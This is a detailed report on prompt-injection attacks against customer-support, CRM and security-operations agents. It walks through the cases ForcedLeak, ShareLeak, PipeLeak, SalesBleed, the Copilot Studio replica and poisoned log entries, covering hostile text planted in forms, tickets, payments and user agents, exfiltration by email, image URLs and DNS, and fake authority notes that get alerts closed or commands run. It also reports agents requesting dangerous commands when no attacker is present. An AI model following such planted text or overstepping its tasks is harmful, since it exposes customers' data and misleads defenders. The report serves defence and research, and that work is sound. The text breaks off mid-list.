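ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to wait for human approval before each change. The agent asked Costello, the person in the conversation, for that approval. He could not see the agent's messages because the software sent them to a different address, so he waited about ten seconds and sent his approval, once for the new user and once for the administrator rights.

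This was an authentication flaw and involved no prompt injection, since the agent carried out what seemed to be an administrator's order. But most of the danger came from the agent. Costello judged that the impersonation alone carried little risk, because an attacker who messaged human support staff in the administrator's name would never have seen the reply. The same message sent to a powerful agent was enough to take over the system.

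AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow changed the shared secret, removed the example agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Organisations running their own copies had to install the update themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and SC Media reported that nobody had observed criminals using the flaw. Costello warns that customers can still build equally powerful agents and connect them just as carelessly.

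### Text planted for the agent to find

Costello's other ServiceNow attack, which AppOmni published in November 2025, required no false identity. The attacker was an ordinary user who could create helpdesk tickets but could not read anyone else's. He planted text in one ticket's description and waited for an administrator to ask an agent to categorise the ticket.

The agent that read the ticket had a harmless job. The planted text instructed it to copy a restricted ticket into the attacker's own, and to get help from other agents if it could not do so alone. ServiceNow's software lets agents find and recruit one another, so a second agent that could edit records made the copy. The attacker then read the restricted information in his own ticket. In other tests, Costello had agents give the attacker's account the administrator role and send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against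 prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack worked because ServiceNow's agents normally act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. Here that was the administrator, although the instruction came from a user with few permissions. The default settings increased the risk by grouping agents on the same channel into one team and letting them discover each other. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended the agents to behave this way, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain defaults.

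There is no flaw to patch, so protection depends on each customer's settings. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring ServiceNow agents, also recommends two free measures: separating harmless agents from powerful ones, and requiring approval for any tool that edits records or sends email. Approval should work better here than it did against the impersonation, because the request would go to the real administrator, who might well question why an agent categorising one ticket needs to edit another.

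Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a controlled demonstration by their company, Blue41, at the Dutch bank bunq. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 and planted text in the description that appears beside the payment. Anyone able to send a customer money could have started the attack, since the sender writes this description. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the software added the description to the assistant's context along with everything else. The assistant then displayed what looked like a request from the bank to sign in again.

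The unauthorised act was the message, which moved no money and changed no records. The customer still had to fall for it, but many would, because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention their real transactions.

The bank's existing prompt injection filters caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed one that resembled an ordinary payment description. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models mostly recognise attacks by their resemblance to earlier ones. Blue41 and bunq discussed showing the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers and watching for unusual output. They then confirmed together that the measures bunq had adopted fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 was helping the bank and published the result as a case study, so the confirmation is not independent.

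Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack similar to the false staff note in the kettle example. Support software often reconstructs a conversation from the quoted text at the bottom of an email, so an attacker can quote a message that nobody sent. In their example, the software displayed the invented quotation as a message from the company's support desk, and the agent accepted it as approval for a $4,200 refund.

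Companies also let agents consult their websites for answers, and outsiders can often write on those websites. De Ceukelaire posted a forum comment about a discount code that did not exist. The company's indexing software stored the comment alongside official policy, so the agent could cite it to customers as fact. In another case, he uploaded a file as his profile picture and made an agent read it instead of the company's real offer. The agent took a discount code from the file.

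A human reviewer may not notice instructions planted in an email, because an email can contain a formatted and a plain version of its text, and the two don't have to match. An employee whose mail program displays the formatted version might see a routine password request while the agent reads instructions in the plain one. The employee would then approve the agent's response without having seen the instructions it was based on.

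Ayoub and De Ceukelaire then describe a plausible scenario in which an agent that monitors a company's support inbox helps an attacker take over the company's own accounts. The attacker first sends an email that tells the agent what to do with the next message from a certain social network, then requests a password reset for the company's account on that network. The network emails a genuine code, and the agent forwards it to the attacker. They also reported a variant that uses the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser to leak codes from a user's email. Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

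### Support by telephone

Thefts like those on Instagram could plausibly happen by phone as companies replace call-centre menus with agents that hold a conversation. Many phone lines already have weak identity checks. Some accept the caller's number as proof of identity, though a caller can forge it. Others ask for details such as a postcode or part of an identity number, and De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number. When a chat agent counted failed attempts, he could sometimes start again by phone.

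The evidence about spoken conversations with AI comes from laboratory experiments. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, built simulated agents for a bank, an IT helpdesk and a delivery company, each with a database of invented records. An attacking program based on OpenAI's GPT-4o spoke with the agents for up to ten exchanges, adapting its approach to their answers. It played five characters, including an impatient customer and someone pretending to work for the company. A language model then judged from the transcript whether the agent had complied.

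Li and colleagues tested seven models under two arrangements. In one, the agent could read customer records directly and compare them with the caller's answers. In the other, it could only send queries to a layer of software in front of the database. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the models.

| Attacker's aim | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
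|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtain private information | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain powers the caller should not have | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The zeros support the diagnosis of the Instagram case. Callers sometimes got past a model that held the answers, but none did when software kept the answers from the model. Keeping the records from the model did much less to stop callers from obtaining, say, a higher credit limit. To handle such a request, the agent must apply a policy that exists only as text in the model's instructions. For the five commercial models, planted instructions succeeded slightly more often when the records were kept from the model, but with about 50 attempts per model for each aim, small differences may be due to chance.

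The rates are a poor guide to today's phone lines. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the bank agent was told never to refuse to help, an instruction that a careful bank would avoid because it pushes a model to comply. But the attackers were mostly synthetic voices. When Li and colleagues had people make the calls, the agents let them past the identity check more often, so a practised fraudster might do better than the synthetic callers did.

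## How have support agents been made to leak customer records?

Tenable's travel agent gave other customers' card details to the person in the chat. Between July 2025 and September 2026, other researchers published five attacks that targeted whole customer databases and copied records out of them. Two worked on agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and three on Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies that sell protection for AI agents demonstrated all five on real products, and nobody has published evidence that criminals used any of them.

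The Agentforce attacks used sales leads, which are records of potential customers, rather than support tickets. But leads are stored in the same CRM as existing customers' records, and strangers can submit text through a support form in much the same way.

### A copy of McKinsey's support agent

Microsoft promoted a customer service agent on its YouTube channel that McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read customers' emails, looked up missing details about the sender and forwarded each request to the right employee. In *AgentFlayer*, the security company Zenity Labs describes building a smaller copy and attacking it. McKinsey's agent drew on several customer databases, while Zenity's copy used a Salesforce CRM. Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025) reports that this was a test database, so no real customer's data was at risk.

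The agent started work whenever an email reached its inbox, whoever had sent it. Zenity's attack had three stages:

1. An email persuaded the agent to reply with the names of its tools and of the files it consulted for answers.
2. A second email named one of those files, a list showing which employee looked after which customer, and the agent sent back the whole list. The copy's list had only about ten rows, but Zenity found that the agent could send about 100 at a time.
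3. A third email directed the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. The reply contained dozens of complete records, as many as would fit.

No employee took part, and each reply arrived within seconds of the attacker's email. Zenity describes the result as the theft of the entire CRM, which slightly overstates what it showed. At 50 records per email, an attacker would need 200 emails to copy 10,000 customer records. A script could easily send them, but someone watching the outgoing mail might notice.

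Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a program that examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like prompt injection. The classifier stopped the emails Zenity had used, but Zenity expects other wording to get through, much as new malware gets past a list of known malware. Its co-founder Michael Bargury told the press that this kind of hijacking is "not a vulnerability you can fix". Zenity has a commercial interest in that view because it sells an alternative, but the NCSC, which has no such interest, reached much the same conclusion about prompt injection in general.

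Zenity also advises deployers to list the exact addresses whose emails may start an agent. This suits an inbox for colleagues or suppliers better than a support inbox, which has to accept mail from strangers. A company could accept only addresses already in its CRM, but De Ceukelaire's forged emails would have passed that check.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) calls Zenity's report "sobering reading", despite an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. The main reason for caution is that Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent. The real agent may have had protections that the promotional video did not show, so the demonstration is good evidence about Copilot Studio but weak evidence about McKinsey. Zenity also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar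 attacks, but Mitchell repeats this figure without saying how Zenity arrived at it.

### ForcedLeak: a trusted address for $5

Companies that use Salesforce can put a form called Web-to-Lead on their websites. Visitors can fill it in without an account, and whatever they type becomes a new record in the CRM. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 words.

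In July 2025 the security company Noma found that text planted by a stranger in a sales lead could take over an Agentforce agent. The text had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead, a routine request. The agent then read the record and followed the stranger's instructions as well as the employee's, as The Hacker News (2025) describes. Noma had mixed harmless instructions with one to collect email addresses from the CRM, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The agent put the email addresses into the URL of an image on an outside server. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this a classic case of image exfiltration under the lethal trifecta.

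Salesforce defended against this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images and other content. An attacker's server would not normally be on the list, but it still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had lapsed, which anyone could buy for about $5. Noma called the domain "a trusted exfiltration channel", according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

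Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce from sending output to any web address not on an approved list. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The flaw's score on a standard 10-point severity scale was 9.1 at first and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

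In its notice, Salesforce described Trusted URLs as "defense-in-depth" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". In other words, it expected some injections to keep succeeding and wanted to limit what they could do. Salesforce told The Register (2025) that it had fixed the flaw, but declined to say whether anyone had abused it.

An approved list also needs upkeep, as the lapsed domain showed. Administrators can add their own addresses to Trusted URLs and can use a wildcard to approve every site under a domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out that an approved address is allowed throughout the company's Salesforce system, not only for agents. An administrator who approves a marketing firm's domain so that its pictures will load may therefore also be allowing agents to send data there.

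### ShareLeak and PipeLeak: out by email

On 15 April 2026 a new company, Capsule Security, published one attack on each platform. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company documents and lists. The attacker typed into an ordinary comments box on a public form, and submitting the form was enough to start the agent.

The planted text imitated a system message, which normally carries an agent's basic settings. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. The agent then searched its connected SharePoint lists and emailed what it found to the attacker through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026)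 reports that the records included customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

Microsoft's safety system marked the request as suspicious, but the data still left the company. The software that watches for confidential data leaving the company raised no alarm, because the agent was allowed to send email through Outlook and this message looked like any other.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers had nothing to install. In Capsule's tests of the flaw, data leaked despite a warning. Claw Times, a news site, wrote that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", and VentureBeat's headline can give the same impression, but neither article describes a test that extracted data after the repair.

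Microsoft also gave ShareLeak an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a product for building agents. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates the entry to 22 January. Its description, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), mentions an exposure of sensitive information over a network but not forms or prompt injection. A customer who read it in January could not have known to check old form submissions, and Capsule's explanation came 12 weeks later.

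ShareLeak scored 7.5 for severity, well below ForcedLeak's 9.4, even though it did not need an employee to ask the agent anything. Its score reflects the worst rating for loss of confidentiality and no damage to the accuracy or availability of data. Such scores are a poor way to rank attacks on agents.

PipeLeak, Capsule's attack on Agentforce, began the same way as ForcedLeak. An attacker planted text through a public lead form, and an employee later asked the agent to review the lead. The agent then called a function that retrieves lead records and emailed the results to the attacker. Salesforce's fix from the previous September restricted web addresses, not email, so it didn't prevent this. The employee saw no sign that the agent had sent anything.

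Capsule had the agent send leads in bulk and found no cap on the number. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the agent would go on to leak the whole CRM. The published accounts describe only the theft of leads, so his claim about the whole CRM is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one if the agent could read other tables.

Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific". Its customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions, and this setup did not. Paz objected that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent", but a company could require approval only for emails to outsiders. An agent that reviews leads may read hundreds of records for each such email it sends.

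Capsule had a better argument about defaults, since few customers change a setting they don't know is risky. Salesforce seems to have accepted this. After the articles appeared, a spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that Agentforce now asked for human confirmation by default before actions involving email, Claw Times reported. When Capsule published, Salesforce had not issued a catalogue entry or a public notice about PipeLeak, so customers who missed the press coverage had little chance of learning that their leads might have been exposed.

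### SalesBleed: past the approved list

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity attacked Agentforce again in 2026 and got data out past the Trusted URLs control. Zenity reported the attack, called SalesBleed, in June. Salesforce finished its repair on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

The attack again came in through Web-to-Lead. According to the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the planted text stayed in the CRM until an employee asked the agent to process the record. Zenity calls the attack zero-click, which is fair even though an employee triggers it, because asking about a lead is not a mistake.

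The agent then used its record-query tool to collect company names and deal sizes. Zenity says it could have asked for anything the tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. Leaking the deal sizes alone would seriously harm a sales team, because a competitor could use them to undercut its offers.

The Trusted URLs feature should have removed any unapproved web address from the agent's output. Zenity got around it by sending the data out through DNS lookups, each of which can carry only a little data. If a company's name and the size of its deal take 40 characters, one lookup can hold about six deals, and a list of 600 would take around 100 lookups. Software can still do this quickly, and many companies monitor DNS traffic less closely than email.

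*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the same weakness also let an attacker use the agent to post phishing messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee would have seen the message arrive from the company's own agent. Poireault writes that repairing the gap in Trusted URLs resolved the issues Zenity had reported. That makes sense for messages that link to a fake login page, but a control on web addresses might not stop a message that asked staff to phone a number.

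### Did the repairs address the cause?

| Attack and date of publication | Way in | What started the agent | Records taken | Way out | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio replica, July 2025 | Email to support inbox | Arrival of the email | Staff list, dozens of CRM records | Email | Filter on incoming text |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Public lead form | Employee's question | Email addresses | Image on a lapsed but trusted domain | Recovered domain, enforced Trusted URLs |
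| ShareLeak, April 2026 | SharePoint form | Submission of the form | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Email | Repair on Microsoft's servers, details not public |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Public lead form | Employee's question | Leads in bulk | Email | Human confirmation by default |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Public lead form | Employee's question | Company names, deal sizes | DNS lookups | Closed the gap in Trusted URLs |

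Over a year, researchers attacked Agentforce through the same entry point, text that a stranger submits in a lead, but got data out by different routes. Each fix that Salesforce has described blocked the route researchers had just used, and none changed how an agent handles the text in a lead. Salesforce may have added filters that it has not announced, but if so, they did not stop Zenity in June 2026.

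There is a good case for blocking the routes by which data can leave an agent, since no complete fix for prompt injection exists. These routes are limited in number, and a blocked route stays blocked whatever the attacker writes. Salesforce could fairly say that it never presented Trusted URLs as a complete fix.

Salesforce blocked the routes for leaking data only one at a time. By September 2025 it knew that an attacker could use a lead form to take over an agent, and it knew which tools its agents could use. Email was an obvious next route, and Zenity had already demonstrated it on Copilot Studio, so PipeLeak looks avoidable. SalesBleed is more forgivable because it relied on an error in a control that Salesforce had built to prevent such leaks, and such errors are common in any software.

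Zenity reported that text planted in an email could make a Microsoft agent send out data by email. Microsoft responded by filtering incoming text, but in November 2025 Capsule planted text through a form instead and still got the data out by email. Microsoft has not explained its second repair, so outsiders can't tell whether it restricted where agents may send email or only improved the filter.

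Neither company is known to have changed how much the agent can read while it is handling a stranger's text. To summarise one lead, an agent needs that lead and perhaps a few related records. In ForcedLeak, if ordinary software had limited the agent to the record the employee asked about, the attacker would have received little more than their own submission, however the data was sent out. Such a strict limit would rule out some useful requests. An employee who asks which of this week's leads looks most promising needs an agent that can read all of this week's leads, but not every lead the company has ever had.

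Similar attacks have targeted products other than these two. In June 2025 Microsoft patched EchoLeak, an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office workers. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which had found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of it and predicted more in other popular agents. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click ways to take data from Copilot, again starting with an email. The attacks Zenity presented in August 2025 also targeted Einstein, an older Salesforce AI product, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

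### The finders' interests, and the search for real thefts

Every company that found these flaws had something to sell. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform. Capsule launched publicly and announced $7 million of investment on the day it published ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Its product checks an agent's tool calls before they run, which is the remedy its findings suggest.

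This gives more reason to doubt the finders' larger claims than the existence of the flaws. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour Zenity reported, paid for the report, and then gave ShareLeak a catalogue entry. Salesforce repaired all three flaws in Agentforce. Vendors have no motive to invent weaknesses in their own products, so their actions are good evidence that the attacks worked. The claims about entire CRMs and thousands of exposed agents come only from the finders.

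There is little public evidence that criminals have used these attacks. STAR Labs lists Microsoft's status for ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". Salesforce would not say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak, and the coverage of PipeLeak and SalesBleed reports no victims. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Capsule's findings as realised harm, but the thefts it refers to took place in Capsule's own tests.

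The trusted domain in ForcedLeak was for sale when Noma found it, so a criminal was probably not using it to collect data at the time. There is no similar clue for the attacks that used email or DNS, and a victim could easily have missed these attacks. The employee who set off PipeLeak noticed nothing, and ShareLeak's emails went out through an approved tool.

These attacks leave a trace because the planted text stays in the CRM or the form's records unless someone deletes it. The Hacker News relays advice to search existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. VentureBeat recommends that companies with SharePoint-triggered agents review the period from 24 November 2025 to 15 January 2026. That period is probably too short, since it begins on the day Capsule found the flaw, which may well have existed earlier. Starting from the day the agent first went live would be safer.

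Thefts that came to light in August 2025 show that criminals wanted the data. They took it from a CRM used by Workday, which makes personnel software, and from a Salesforce database at Google. Mitchell writes that the thieves posed as human resources or IT staff in the Workday case, and in the Google case persuaded administrators to install a fake version of a Salesforce data tool. Both methods deceived people and needed no AI agent, which may be part of the reason nobody has yet reported a theft through a lead form.

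## How can logs and alerts mislead an agent that defends a network?

Logs contain text that attackers wrote. When an intruder probes a website, the server records the request, and the agent in the security operations centre (SOC) later reads it to work out what happened. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that one web request can therefore carry both an attack and an instruction to overlook it. Withholding strangers' text from the agent would often remove the best evidence of what the intruder was trying to do.

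### What outsiders can write in a log

Every request to a website includes a URL and usually a user agent, a line that identifies the browser and its version. The visitor's software supplies both, so an attacker can put a sentence in either. An attacker can also choose the username in a failed login, the name in a DNS query and much of an email's header. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage to this list. Attackers can also get text into error logs because, according to Shah's *LogJack* (2026), an application that fails on a user's input typically copies that input into the error message.

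Length limits offer little protection. According to LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the web standard sets no maximum length for a user agent. The documented Windows limit for a username is 20 characters, but when the researcher attempted a login with 120 characters in both the username and domain fields, Windows recorded all 240.

Some parts of a log entry, such as the time, the server's response and the amount of data sent, come from the organisation's own systems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends keeping these fields separate from those that outsiders supply, so that software that links events never relies on an attacker's raw text.

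A firewall that blocks a malicious request normally logs its text word for word, so an agent asked to review blocked traffic still reads it. The block may even help the attacker, because the SOC is more likely to look at a blocked request than an ordinary one.

Planted text may not reach the agent intact, because log systems shorten and reformat what they collect. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, describes tests of which fields carry planted text through a working company's log system to the agents that read the logs.

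### One alert, from arrival to verdict

Suppose an attacker targets an insurer's claims website at 02:14. The attacker enters database commands in place of a claim number, and the website's old search page runs them. Detection software raises an alert and gives the SOC's agent this record:

| Field | Content | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 | The insurer's server |
| Source address | A rented server abroad | The attacker chooses the server but cannot write a message here |
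| URL | The claims search page, followed by database commands | The attacker |
| User agent | A browser's name, then a note that appears to come from the insurer's security testers, with a ticket number, describing the traffic as a scheduled test | The attacker |
| Response | Success, 4.1 MB sent | The insurer's server |

The agent labels each alert benign, suspicious or malicious and writes a one-line summary. Alerts labelled benign close automatically. The database commands suggest an attack, but a genuine security test would contain them too, and the note attributes them to such a test. The agent labels the alert benign and summarises it as an authorised test, quoting the ticket number. At 08:00 an analyst sees it listed among 140 closed alerts and has no reason to open it.

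The record contained enough evidence for the agent to reach the right verdict. A claims search normally returns about 30 kB, so a reply of 4.1 MB suggests that the attacker copied a large part of the database. Ordinary software could also have compared the source address with a list of the testers' machines. The attacker needed only an agent whose verdict could close an alert, not access to the insurer's network or a powerful tool.

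A false verdict like this is one of three harms that planted telemetry can cause. An agent might also disclose telemetry, which would show an attacker the network's layout and what the SOC has noticed, or respond harmfully by changing a setting or running a command. Researchers have measured false verdicts and planted commands in laboratory tests, and have demonstrated harmful responses on real products. There is less evidence of disclosure. None of the cases below had a known victim.

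### How often does planted text hide an attack?

The most detailed study of false verdicts is *Poisoning the Watchtower*, from May 2026. Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial log entries for each task, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious entry. They then gave the entries to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The planted text took four forms:

- Direct override: an order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless.
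- Persona hijack: a message that appears to come from someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator who has approved the traffic.
- Context manipulation: an imitation of the log's own formatting, which makes the entry seem to end and an official verdict seem to follow.
- Obfuscated payload: an instruction dressed up to look like encoded data.

The model had to classify entries, summarise them and recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried each form of attack on each of these tasks, with no defence and with three simple ones, for a total of 48 combinations. The first defence labelled every field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the labels but replaced the filter with a restriction that limited the model's output to a few prewritten options.

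Persona hijacks, in which the attacker poses as a colleague, got malicious entries classified as benign 68% of the time when there was no defence. Direct overrides, which give the model a blunt order and are the best-known kind of prompt injection, never did.

Summaries were the most vulnerable output. Context manipulation succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, and in 38% even when the model had to use prewritten options. The undefended summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They almost never called it benign outright, so a supervisor who searched them for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every failure.

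The defences cut the average success rate across all tasks and attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes direct overrides and obfuscated payloads, which rarely or never worked and which an attacker has no reason to use. The table therefore gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best against each defence.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response | Average over all four attacks and three tasks |
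|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 27% |
| Labelled fields | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17% |
| Labels and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Labels and prewritten options | 33% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

Against an attacker who picks the best method, prewritten options do no better overall than the phrase filter. They may even do harm in classification, where persona hijacks succeeded 15% of the time with labels alone and 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed options. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a false claim of authority sways the model more when it has few answers to choose from. The difference exceeds the study's margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, but the study did not test that explanation separately.

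These percentages are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, the logs were artificial, and the model could not look anything up to check a claim. The study also shows how quickly such results go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from the findings of earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but in the real test they hid none.

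### False leads and casual questions

A summary can also correctly report that an attack happened but identify the wrong machine as its source. In 2025 SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company Trustwave (now part of LevelBlue), planted text in the logs of a web server, a remote login service and a Windows computer. It used a different, unnamed model to summarise each log, and all three summaries gave a false source address. The Windows summary also named a payroll computer as the source of the failed login. An analyst might then examine the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

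SpiderLabs published a handful of successes and no count of failures, so its tests show that the method can work but not how often. Its agents were plain chatbots with a two-sentence instruction. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, SpiderLabs held back the Windows example while it consulted Microsoft, which decided that the problem did not need immediate attention. SpiderLabs had asked about the long username and domain fields, so Microsoft's decision does not apply to Microsoft's AI products.

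In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima (2026) measured how often planted text could hide evidence from a forensic agent, which searches a compromised computer for traces of an intruder. The agent used Velociraptor, a tool for examining many computers remotely. Nakajima hid text in the settings of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at a fixed time. Brackets and quotation marks in the text made the task's data appear to end early, so the rest of the text looked like a separate message.

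How often the models missed the evidence depended heavily on how the analyst phrased the request. With a detailed request that listed the steps, named the warning signs and required a fixed output format, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B never missed the evidence in 50 trials. It missed the evidence in all 50 trials with each of two less detailed requests, and in 49 of 50 with a casual one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it in at most 34% of trials for any request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B missed it in 12% of trials even with the detailed request, so Nakajima's description of the rate with that request as roughly zero for every model understates it.

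Nakajima credits the fixed output format with most of the improvement. But the detailed request also told the agent what to look for, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Pandey and Bhujang's results cast doubt on Nakajima's explanation, since fixed options alone left their model fairly easy to mislead. Either way, an analyst who types a quick question may make the agent easier to fool.

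In the same talk, Nakajima made the agent report a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and give invented reasons. He also cited a malware sample, found by the security company Check Point, that contained text meant to make an AI report that it had found no malware. The idea has therefore spread from published research to malware, although the sample alone does not show that it ever worked.

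### Can telemetry leak through an explanation?

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries to Google Cloud customers. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how researchers sent a test service a request whose user agent field contained planted text. When a user pressed the button to explain the log entry, the assistant's answer included a link to a fake login page. The user could see the planted text only by opening a section of additional details.

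The attacker needed no account, only a service that accepted requests from the internet, and could have sent the same text to thousands of organisations. The user still had to click the link and enter a password, so Tenable demonstrated phishing through a tool the user had good reason to trust.

Planted text could plausibly have made the assistant disclose the customer's own data. The assistant had permission to list a customer's cloud resources and could look for badly configured permissions. Tenable wrote that it "should be possible" for planted text to make the assistant do this and put the answers into a link, but did not report doing it.

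Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links. This change makes the phishing and the suggested leak much harder, but it would not stop planted text from making a summary leave out an attack.

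Velociraptor has a function that sends data to OpenAI's service for analysis. Nakajima reports that he used this function to steal data in an isolated test environment, with an attacker's server in place of OpenAI's. He measured success rates only for hiding evidence, so it is unclear how reliably the theft works.

### From reading a log to running a command

Shah tested whether text in cloud logs could make an agent run commands. The agent was meant to diagnose faults in a company's cloud systems. It could read records and request commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they ran. Many of the 32 planted texts imitated repair instructions and cited invented company procedures. Shah presented each text five times to eight models in April 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both released that year.

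| Model | Requested the planted command exactly | Requested any dangerous command | Requested a dangerous command when the logs were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
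| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The newer models mostly did better, but the first column understates the problem. Sonnet never requested a planted command, but it requested some other dangerous command in 19% of the attacks and in none of the trials with harmless logs. The planted text apparently still influenced it. Opus requested dangerous commands about as often without an attacker as with one, so an agent that changes systems too readily is a risk even when nobody is manipulating it.

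Noticing an attack also did not guarantee safety. Opus identified 80% of the attacks and Sonnet 72%, but both still requested dangerous commands in some trials. Gemini recognised one text as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then requested the rest of the attacker's command.

The agents in the table had instructions to investigate and fix problems. When Shah told them to report their findings and fix nothing, Llama still requested the planted command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in less than 2%. Commercial filters helped much less. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Timestamps, error codes and server names apparently made the attacks look like routine records.

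Nakajima's forensic agent could run commands through Velociraptor with high privileges. The planted text presented opening a note as part of the investigation. The agent opened it, and the note led it to start a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The agent then did the same on a connected Linux machine. Nakajima found that Velociraptor's more limited investigator role would have prevented these commands but not the hidden evidence or the false leads, because the agent needs no special permission to read a log and misreport it.

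Agents that keep software running can be misled in a similar way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which crafted requests produced misleading telemetry that led such agents to compromise the servers they managed. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance.

### Ghostjacking: an attack in a blocked request

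In August 2026, Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, presented a set of attacks called Ghostjacking at DEF CON. One of them took over a company's domain through the company's firewall log.

The firewall belonged to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites and filters out suspicious requests. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the steps:

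1. Tenet sent a request that the firewall would block, with text in the user agent that imitated a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS records.
2. The firewall blocked the request and copied the text into its log.
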